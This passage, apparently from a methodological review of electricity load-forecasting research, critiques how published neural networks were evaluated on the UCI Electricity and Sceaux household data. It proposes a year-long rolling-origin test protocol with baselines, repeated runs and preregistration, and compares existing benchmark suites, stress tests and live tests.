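The data cleaning may account for part of the difference. Alsharekh and colleagues describe a three-sigma rule for outliers, but the printed formula replaces every load more than one standard deviation above the mean with a single value, the mean plus two standard deviations. If they did this to the test data, a model would not need to predict the height of peaks. The formula for missing values also fills longer gaps with zeros, which are easy to predict. They also applied a Box–Cox transformation, which compresses high loads, so no single factor converts the errors back to kilowatts.

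The same paper's introduction gives identical scores for hourly and daily data, including an RMSE of 0.0447 and an $R^2$ of 0.9759. The results section reports these two values for the daily data only. The introduction seems to repeat the daily scores by mistake, together with the hourly MAPE.

### A far lower MSE with almost the same MAPE

Ahmed and colleagues use the same record and compare their network with that of Le and colleagues:

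| Resolution | MSE, Le | MSE, Ahmed | MAPE, Le | MAPE, Ahmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0.051 | 0.0001 | 11.66 | 11.39 |
| Hour | 0.298 | 0.0009 | 50.09 | 50.29 |
| Day | 0.065 | 0.0002 | 19.15 | 18.57 |
| Week | 0.049 | 0.0002 | 21.28 | 16.20 |

On hourly data, Ahmed and colleagues report an MSE about 330 times lower than Le and colleagues do, so their typical errors should be about 18 times smaller, but their MAPE is slightly higher. Dividing all loads and forecasts by a constant would have this effect, because it shrinks the MSE but not the MAPE. Ahmed and colleagues normalised their data and do not state whether they converted the errors back to the original units. If their hourly errors were in kilowatts, the MAE and MAPE would imply a typical load of 38 watts, compared with 780 watts for Le and colleagues.

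The two networks have about the same MAPE on minute, hourly and daily data, and the newer one's MAPE is 24% lower on weekly data. Even this comparison is uncertain, because many normalisation methods subtract a constant as well as rescaling the data, and subtracting a constant changes the MAPE.

The network also has seven outputs, matching the number of measured variables in the file. If the MSE averages over all seven, it includes errors for voltage, current and the sub-meters. The paper does not explain how it gets one score from seven outputs.

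The test period is unclear as well. Ahmed and colleagues describe a 60/40 split between training and testing, then a 70/30 split, and also mention 5-fold cross-validation. They do not state which design produced the tables, or whether the cross-validation kept the data in time order. In a chronological split, a 40% test set starts in late April 2009 and a 30% test set in September 2009, so only the larger one includes the summer of 2009.

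### The missing naive forecasts

None of the six papers after Kim and Cho includes a last-value or seasonal naive forecast. Such baselines are easy to run on this dataset, and Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial on *naive methods for forecasting household electricity consumption* builds three and tests them with a rolling origin. ChandraMohan's 2026 study includes forecasts for this house that repeat the previous day's or week's values, but its 42-day test periods are shorter than those used here.

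The closest substitute is the ARIMA model of Saad Saoud and colleagues. With their settings, it forecasts an average of past loads weighted toward recent values, and uses that same value for every later step. Its RMSE is 1.00 kW on hourly data and 0.386 kW on daily data.

An even simpler reference is to forecast the average load every day. Its RMSE is about the standard deviation, 0.41 kW. Repeating yesterday's load has an RMSE of

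$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one day's load and the next. This gives the correlation at which yesterday's load would be as accurate as each published model:

| Daily forecast | RMSE | Compared with the average load | Correlation needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, in Le and colleagues | 0.503 | 23% higher | 0.25 |
| LSTM, in Le and colleagues | 0.491 | 20% higher | 0.28 |
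| Average load | 0.41 | – | 0.50 |
| ARIMA, in Saad Saoud and colleagues | 0.386 | 6% lower | 0.56 |
| CNN-LSTM, Kim and Cho | 0.322 | 21% lower | 0.69 |
| LSTM, in Saad Saoud and colleagues | 0.309 | 25% lower | 0.72 |
| CNN and BiLSTM, Le and colleagues | 0.255 | 38% lower | 0.81 |
| Wavelets and Transformer, Saad Saoud and colleagues | 0.238 | 42% lower | 0.83 |

The table is based on the assumptions that all scores are in kilowatts and that the load varied as much in the tests as in the whole record. If both hold, the two baselines that the CNN-LSTM beat on daily data were worse than forecasting the average load every day. The CNN-LSTM improves on that constant forecast by 21%, which is useful but far from almost perfect.

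The LSTM appears twice, with errors of 0.491 and 0.309. The second is lower than the CNN-LSTM's error, so the benefit of adding a CNN disappears when a different group sets up the plain LSTM. On weekly data, the support vector regression of Saad Saoud and colleagues has an RMSE of 0.179, compared with 0.309 for the CNN-LSTM and 0.220 for Le and colleagues' network. These results come from different papers, so differences in split and horizon may contribute to the gaps. Saad Saoud and colleagues' table also contains an error, because it lists an hourly MAE for the LSTM (0.927) that is larger than its RMSE (0.692), and MAE cannot exceed RMSE.

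### Evidence about the architectures

The most useful evidence comes from models that the same group trained on the same data. Saad Saoud and colleagues ran their wavelet method with a CNN-LSTM and a Transformer. The Transformer's RMSE was 10% to 18% lower at all four resolutions, although it had fewer weights (about 340,000 versus 422,000). This supports the Transformer for this house, but the comparison did not include repeated runs or a significance test.

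The same paper provides weaker evidence for the wavelets. The plain CNN-LSTM scores come from Kim and Cho, so the wavelets are not the only difference between the models. Saad Saoud and colleagues also describe decomposing the dataset before forecasting, but do not state whether they computed each component from earlier readings only. Using later readings is a known source of leakage.

Khan and colleagues (2021) tested the two parts of their network separately. The GRU with shortcuts had an hourly RMSE of 0.429, and adding the filters lowered it by about 2%, to 0.419. Differences between training runs could be that large.

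Khan and colleagues (2020) trained five networks themselves. On the hourly Sceaux data, RMSE was 0.67 for the CNN, 0.61 for the LSTM, 0.58 for their combination, 0.56 for the LSTM autoencoder and 0.47 for the full model. But on hourly data from a Korean commercial building, the plain LSTM came first and the full model third. The extra layers may improve forecasts for the French house, but the full model's advantage did not carry over to the only other building they tested.

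Ahmed and colleagues also compare combinations of layers in a table, but two of its three rows match older results. The scores for a CNN with an LSTM are identical to those published for a CNN-LSTM on weekly data, and the scores for a CNN with a BiLSTM are identical to those of the same CNN-LSTM on daily data. The table therefore cannot show what the BiLSTM adds.

Together, these published results support the claim that several neural networks forecast this house's daily load better than its long-run average does. They do not show that a BiLSTM, an autoencoder or extra convolutional layers reduce error in general, or that the networks of 2025 forecast better than those of 2019.

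## A full protocol, its cost and the benchmarks that apply it

The remedies for the weaknesses of a single-split comparison can be combined into one test. The version below compares a new network with an earlier one and several simple baselines, and works on both UCI Electricity and the Sceaux record.

### Nine steps

1. State the decision that the forecast serves, and take the horizon from it. At Sceaux, a home battery controller might plan the next day at midnight. For UCI Electricity, a supplier might need tomorrow's load for each client. Both need hours 1 to 24.
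2. Fix the data. Start from the original UCI files and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Average the readings into hours. For UCI Electricity, keep the clients with readings since January 2012 and leave the two clock-change hours of 2014 out of the score. For Sceaux, score an hour only if the meter recorded at least 45 of its 60 minutes. Fill gaps in the inputs from earlier weeks.
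3. Reserve the final year for the test, which is 2014 for UCI Electricity and 26 November 2009 to 25 November 2010 for Sceaux. Use the year before it for validation.
4. Forecast from every midnight of the test year, and retrain once a month on all the data up to that point.
5. Include the daily and weekly copies, an average of recent days or weeks, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, boosted trees, and the strongest earlier network.
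6. Give every trained model 40 tuning trials, with the lookback window among the settings. Choose by the error on the validation year and keep the chosen settings for all 12 fits.
7. Train each network at least five times at every fit, with new seeds each time. Decide beforehand what counts as a failed run. One option is to hold back the latest four weeks from training and count a run as failed if its error on them is higher than the weekly copy's.
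8. Before computing any test error, write down the main error measure, the statistical test and the smallest useful gap. MAE in kilowatts suits the single house, and MASE with a weekly scale, averaged over clients, suits UCI Electricity. For both, a block bootstrap of the daily gaps can supply the confidence interval.
9. Publish every forecast with its model, run, origin, target hour and measured load.

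A plain copy can also be too easy to beat on real data, so step 5 includes an average. *BuildingsBench* (Emami, Sahu and Graf, 2023) tested day-ahead forecasts on 953 homes. Copying the previous day gave a median RMSE of 98% of the mean load, and averaging the same hour over the past seven days gave 78%, about 21% lower. The earlier formula for independent noise predicts a 24% reduction, so noise explains most of the gain. For 970 larger loads, which have less noise, averaging reduced the error by less than 2%.

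Authors can carry out step 8 by posting a dated plan on a public site, as some energy researchers already do. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), for example, is a preregistered comparison of forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic price zones.

Step 9 lets readers compute another error measure, add a baseline or repeat the significance test without training anything. If the Sceaux papers had included their forecasts, readers would not have to infer the units and horizons from the printed scores. Readers can also plot the forecasts, which sometimes shows more than an average does. Qiao and colleagues show a forecast by the pretrained model TimesFM that misses the sharp spikes in the series despite a good-looking MASE of 0.662. The files are small, since a year of forecasts for 321 clients over five runs is about 14 million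 values, or 56 megabytes at four bytes each.

### What the protocol costs

Twelve fits with five runs each make 60 trainings per network and dataset, and the 40 tuning trials bring the total to 100. If one training takes ten minutes on the Sceaux data and an hour on UCI Electricity, two networks need about 233 hours on one graphics card, or nearly ten days. Training each network once on each dataset would take less than two and a half hours. The baselines add little time, since the copies and averages need no training and the final linear regression needs only 12 quick fits.

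The number of origins is the wrong place to save. A trained network can forecast from all 365 midnights at almost no extra cost, so the savings have to come from fewer trainings. The next table uses the earlier illustrative standard deviations of the gap (10 W between months, 5 W between runs and 5 W for their interaction) and treats the 12 months as independent:

| Design | Trainings per network | Standard error of the gap | What it gives up |
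|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, five new seeds each time | 60 | 3.0 W | – |
| Retraining every three months, five new seeds each time | 20 | 3.2 W | Results for a company that retrains monthly |
| Monthly retraining, one new seed each time | 12 | 3.5 W | A separate estimate of the variation between seeds |
| One fit, five seeds | 5 | 3.7 W | All evidence about retraining |
| One fit, one seed | 1 | 6.0 W | Any estimate of the variation between seeds |

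With these numbers, the 12-training design has only a slightly larger standard error than the full one. Including the 40 tuning trials, it takes 52 trainings instead of 100. A team with less computing power could reasonably choose it, or the design with one fit and five seeds. For networks that often fail to train, the full design is safer, because 12 runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Retraining less often can also change the true gap between the two networks, if one loses more accuracy than the other as its training data ages, and the standard errors don't include this effect.

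In the smaller designs, tuning takes most of the computing time. Cutting the search from 40 trials to 20 saves more time than dropping all 12 monthly fits would, but raises the risk that a network with many settings stays poorly tuned. Authors can also compare fewer networks. They should keep the averages and the regression, which need almost no computation, and limit their claim to the networks they tested. Someone who works with many datasets can develop a model on a small selection first. *fev-bench* offers a subset of 20 of its 100 tasks for this purpose, with roughly the same model rankings as the full set.

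### An example of a results table

All the numbers in this table are invented. The table shows MAE in kilowatts for the Sceaux house, averaged over the test year and all successful runs. The skill column compares each model with the weekly copy. The gap is the model's MAE minus the new network's, in watts, with a 95% interval.

| Model | Hours 1–6 | Hours 7–12 | Hours 13–18 | Hours 19–24 | All hours | Skill | Gap to new network | Runs failed |
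|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly copy | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.600 | 0% | 125 (95 to 155) | – |
| Four-week average | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.510 | 15% | 35 (12 to 58) | – |
| Linear regression | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.490 | 18% | 15 (−6 to 36) | 0 of 12 |
| Boosted trees | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.485 | 19% | 10 (−10 to 30) | 0 of 60 |
| Earlier network | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.480 | 20% | 5 (−13 to 23) | 0 of 60 |
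| New network | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.475 | 21% | – | 2 of 60 |

The new network has the lowest error, but the data only show that it is better than the weekly copy and the four-week average. The intervals for the difference in error between it and each of the other three models include zero.

Suppose the authors had first run the usual test, with an 80/20 split, one run per network and default settings for the earlier one. The MAEs were 0.500 and 0.475 kW, a lead of 25 W or 5% for the new network. The lead then shrank as the authors improved the comparison:

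| Comparison | New network's lead |
|---|---|
| One split, one run, only the new network tuned | 25 W |
| Both networks tuned with 40 trials | 16 W |
| Five runs of each | 11 W |
| A full test year with monthly retraining | 5 W |

A significance test on the original split would not have prevented the mistake. If the daily gap has a standard deviation of 100 W and a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, the 288 test days give a 95% interval of 5 to 45 W, which excludes zero. That result is correct for those two trained networks in those months, but it does not account for the earlier network's poor settings, the lucky seed or the missing winter.

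The final interval, −13 to 23 W, contains both zero and the 10 W difference that this household would notice. This result should therefore be reported as a failure to distinguish the two networks, not as evidence that they are equally accurate.

For UCI Electricity, the table should also give the share of clients for whom each model has the lower error, and each model's error on the clients' summed load.

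### How existing benchmark suites compare

A benchmark suite is a collection of datasets with shared rules and code for testing models. TFB (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares statistical, machine-learning and neural-network methods on 25 multivariate datasets and 8,068 univariate series. GIFT-Eval (2024) and fev-bench test pretrained models alongside other kinds, while TIME (Qiao and colleagues) tests only pretrained models. BuildingsBench covers electricity use in buildings.

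| Suite | Forecast origins | Models for comparison | Runs and uncertainty | Energy content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFB, by Qiu and colleagues | Rolling over the last 20% of each dataset, networks trained once | Linear regression, statistical models, trees, networks | Single scores, no repeated runs described | UCI Electricity, four ETT sets, solar, wind |
| *GIFT-Eval* | At most 20 separate windows per series | 17 statistical, neural and pretrained models | Average ranks and relative errors | 16 datasets |
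| *fev-bench* | 1 to 20 windows per task | Seasonal naive, statistical models, trees, networks, pretrained models | Intervals over tasks, failures counted | 26 datasets |
| TIME, by Qiao and colleagues | Adjacent windows over whole seasonal cycles | 12 pretrained models | Pretrained models used without further training | 4 datasets |
| BuildingsBench, by Emami and colleagues | Every day of all available years, or of six months for models trained on the building | Copies, a seven-day average, regression, trees, networks | Intervals over buildings, no repeated runs described | Over 1,900 buildings |

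(The counts for *GIFT-Eval*, *fev-bench* and TIME come from *fev-bench*, which counts each time resolution of a dataset separately.)

BuildingsBench is the closest match to the protocol and contains both UCI datasets. It includes 359 of the 370 Portuguese clients and lists the French house as Sceaux. All its models forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 168. The largest Transformer, trained only on simulated American buildings, forecast the Sceaux house's load with an RMSE of 0.72 kW, or 67% of the mean load. This is a useful reference because its horizon and units are clear. The first papers on the house report hourly RMSEs between 0.42 and 0.60 kW, but some of these may be for forecasts only one hour ahead.

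BuildingsBench also has weaknesses. Emami and colleagues filled missing readings by linear interpolation, which uses readings from after the gap, and filled gaps longer than a week with zeros. They also replaced isolated spikes with the median of a 24-hour window, which could remove some real peaks. Models trained on a single building get only six months of its data, followed by a six-month test. Six months of training data is realistic for a new customer but doesn't cover all seasons. For the larger loads, linear regression had an error of 25%, against 17% for the seven-day average. The regression had to learn 168 weights for each target hour from about 150 days of data, so it was probably too poorly fitted to be a strong baseline.

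For homes, the seven-day average had a median error of 77.9%, slightly lower than the pretrained Transformer's 79.3%. Copying the previous day gave 98.4%, so the Transformer could have looked like a clear success in a benchmark without such an average.

The suites rarely test a whole year. TFB tests UCI Electricity on the standard period, which starts in late May. In *fev-bench*, each hourly electricity price task covers 20 days, in 20 windows of 24 hours, and the hourly load task for European countries covers 140 days. Starting a window at every step does not make up for a short test period. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts one at every step for web traffic at the payment company Alipay and obtains about 16 million predictions per model, all within 23 days of one summer. It tunes each network on validation data and trains it with three seeds, but it contains no energy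 data.

Qiao and colleagues choose test lengths that cover full seasonal cycles and horizons that match how people use the forecasts. In *GIFT-Eval*, by contrast, many horizons are far longer than a day-ahead decision needs. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) lists the benchmark's horizons as 6 to 48 steps for short forecasts, 480 to 600 for medium ones and 720 to 900 for long ones.

TFB's main strength is that it compares older methods with recent networks. On its wind power data, linear regression had an error of 0.583, lower than Crossformer's 0.590 and PatchTST's 0.652. However, TFB doesn't include a seasonal naive forecast. It tries up to eight settings per method and reports the best result, but the paper's description doesn't make clear whether that result is chosen by validation or test error. As is common, TFB refits the statistical methods at every forecast origin but trains the networks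 only once.

They provide the strongest evidence so far that the missing last batch can matter. On ETTh2 at 336 hours, they tested three models with different batch sizes and discarded the incomplete batch each time:

| Batch size | PatchTST | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing lost) | 0.420 | **0.412** |
| 32 | 0.414 | **0.408** |
| 64 | **0.400** | 0.402 |
| 512 | **0.348** | 0.374 |

FEDformer, an early forecasting Transformer, is more accurate than PatchTST when every test window is scored. If the incomplete last batch is dropped, PatchTST appears more accurate at batch sizes of 64 or more. At a batch size of 512, this discards 497 of the 2,545 test windows, and those are evidently much harder than the rest. TFB keeps the last batch.

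*fev-bench* has the broadest selection of energy data, including European and Texan grid data and three load forecasting competitions, but neither UCI dataset. Its European load tasks also give models the weather for the hours they forecast. This weather was apparently reconstructed afterward rather than taken from archived forecasts, so the results may be too optimistic for models that use it. When a model fails on a task, *fev-bench* substitutes the seasonal naive score and reports the number of failures. When a pretrained model has trained on a task's data, it substitutes the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. Both rules keep the comparison on the same 100 tasks. The intervals measure how results vary between tasks but not between training runs, which is enough for someone who downloads a finished model.

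### Stress tests

A full test year includes ordinary winter weather and holidays but may not include an extreme event. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, heating demand reached record levels while power stations froze and sensors failed. Load models that had low errors in ordinary tests became unreliable. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, demand models made errors several times their usual size. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) cite both cases in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* and argue that benchmarks should include controlled versions of such failures.

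In their proposal, a tester takes a normal input $X$ and applies a defined failure $\phi$ with known parameters $\Theta$:

$$\tilde X=\phi(X;\Theta).$$

Each parameter must measure something practical, such as the length of a sensor fault. The tester raises the severity step by step and reports the error at each level, instead of one average across all levels.

For the Sceaux house, $\phi$ could freeze the meter at its last reading for the final $d$ hours before midnight. The test would then give each model's MAE for $d$ = 0, 6, 24 and 72. The error of a model that relies on the latest hours should rise quickly as $d$ grows, while the weekly copy's error would not change until the fault reached the days it copies.

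Zhao and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, all of which have plausible versions in load data:

| | Temporary event | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| One series | A meter freezes for a day | A factory closes and its readings become patchy |
| Several series | Half the clients' clocks are an hour off | A fault spreads from one group of meters to the next |

Some researchers object that invented scenarios are less realistic than historical events. Zhao and colleagues reply that real disasters are too rare to test every kind of failure at several levels of severity. They also expect that larger training collections will not solve the problem, because the next crisis may differ from all earlier ones. If developers tune their models to the published scenarios, the organisers can hold back some combinations of parameters.

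These replies are more convincing for faulty inputs than for changes in demand. A frozen meter doesn't change the house's true load, so the tester can score the forecast against real measurements. To simulate a heat wave, the tester also has to assume how people would respond, and the result depends on that assumption. Recorded events such as the Texas storm are better evidence for demand shocks, though there are few of them.

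Zhao and colleagues also suggest that stress tests reduce the problem of pretrained models having already seen the test data, because the altered input is new. This protection is incomplete because the frozen-meter test leaves the target unchanged, so a model that had memorised it could still benefit. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is not yet known whether stress tests would change the ranking of load models. A stress test can supplement the test year but not replace it, since most of a forecast's value comes from ordinary days.

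### Cost and comparability

A ten-day computation is an obstacle for a student with one shared graphics card. The designs with 5 or 12 trainings roughly halve the computing time, and published forecasts reduce it further. Once one group has posted its forecasts for the test year, the next group can train only its own model and compare the two sets of forecasts day by day. This saves as much computation as copying scores from earlier papers, and it also allows a paired test. The later group still has to check that the earlier one tuned its model well. If even five trainings are too many, a group can publish a single run and describe it as a preliminary result.

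Like a fixed split, the protocol makes papers comparable, because everyone uses the same test year, origins and scored hours. Authors can also report the old 80/20 result in an extra column for comparison with earlier papers.

Researchers have already adapted their methods to UCI Electricity, and testing on a fixed year does not correct for this. The protocol adds the first months of 2014 to the standard test period, but researchers have long used those months for training and validation, so they are not new data. Supporting a claim about today's customers requires more recent data.

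### Live tests

Live tests provide the cleanest new data because developers submit their forecasts before the events happen, so no model can have trained on the answers. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes one such platform with 186 energy series. The platform had collected more than 3.9 million forecast values in over 5,000 rounds. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) applies the same rule to public data streams.

The Nordic carbon-intensity study includes a test period that starts after the pretrained models were released, so the models did not train on it. However, the researchers made those forecasts after the outcomes were known, so they could in principle have adjusted their choices. They therefore also keep a live log, in which a scheduled program issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after midnight, before most of the target hours have passed.

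*fev-bench* points out that developers would have to wait months for the results of a live test, which is impractical while they are still changing a model. For load forecasting, a live test that covers every season takes a year, and one that covers two winters takes longer. Live tests also cannot use the two UCI datasets, which ended in 2010 and 2014. They solve only the problem of leaked answers, so a poorly tuned baseline or a lucky training run can still mislead.

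A practical compromise is to develop and compare models with the protocol, then enter the finished versions in a live test. *TS-Arena* also releases an archive of its past rounds every three months, so developers can test on recent energy data without waiting for live results. Each release is sure to be unseen data only for models trained before it came out, because later models may have been trained on it.
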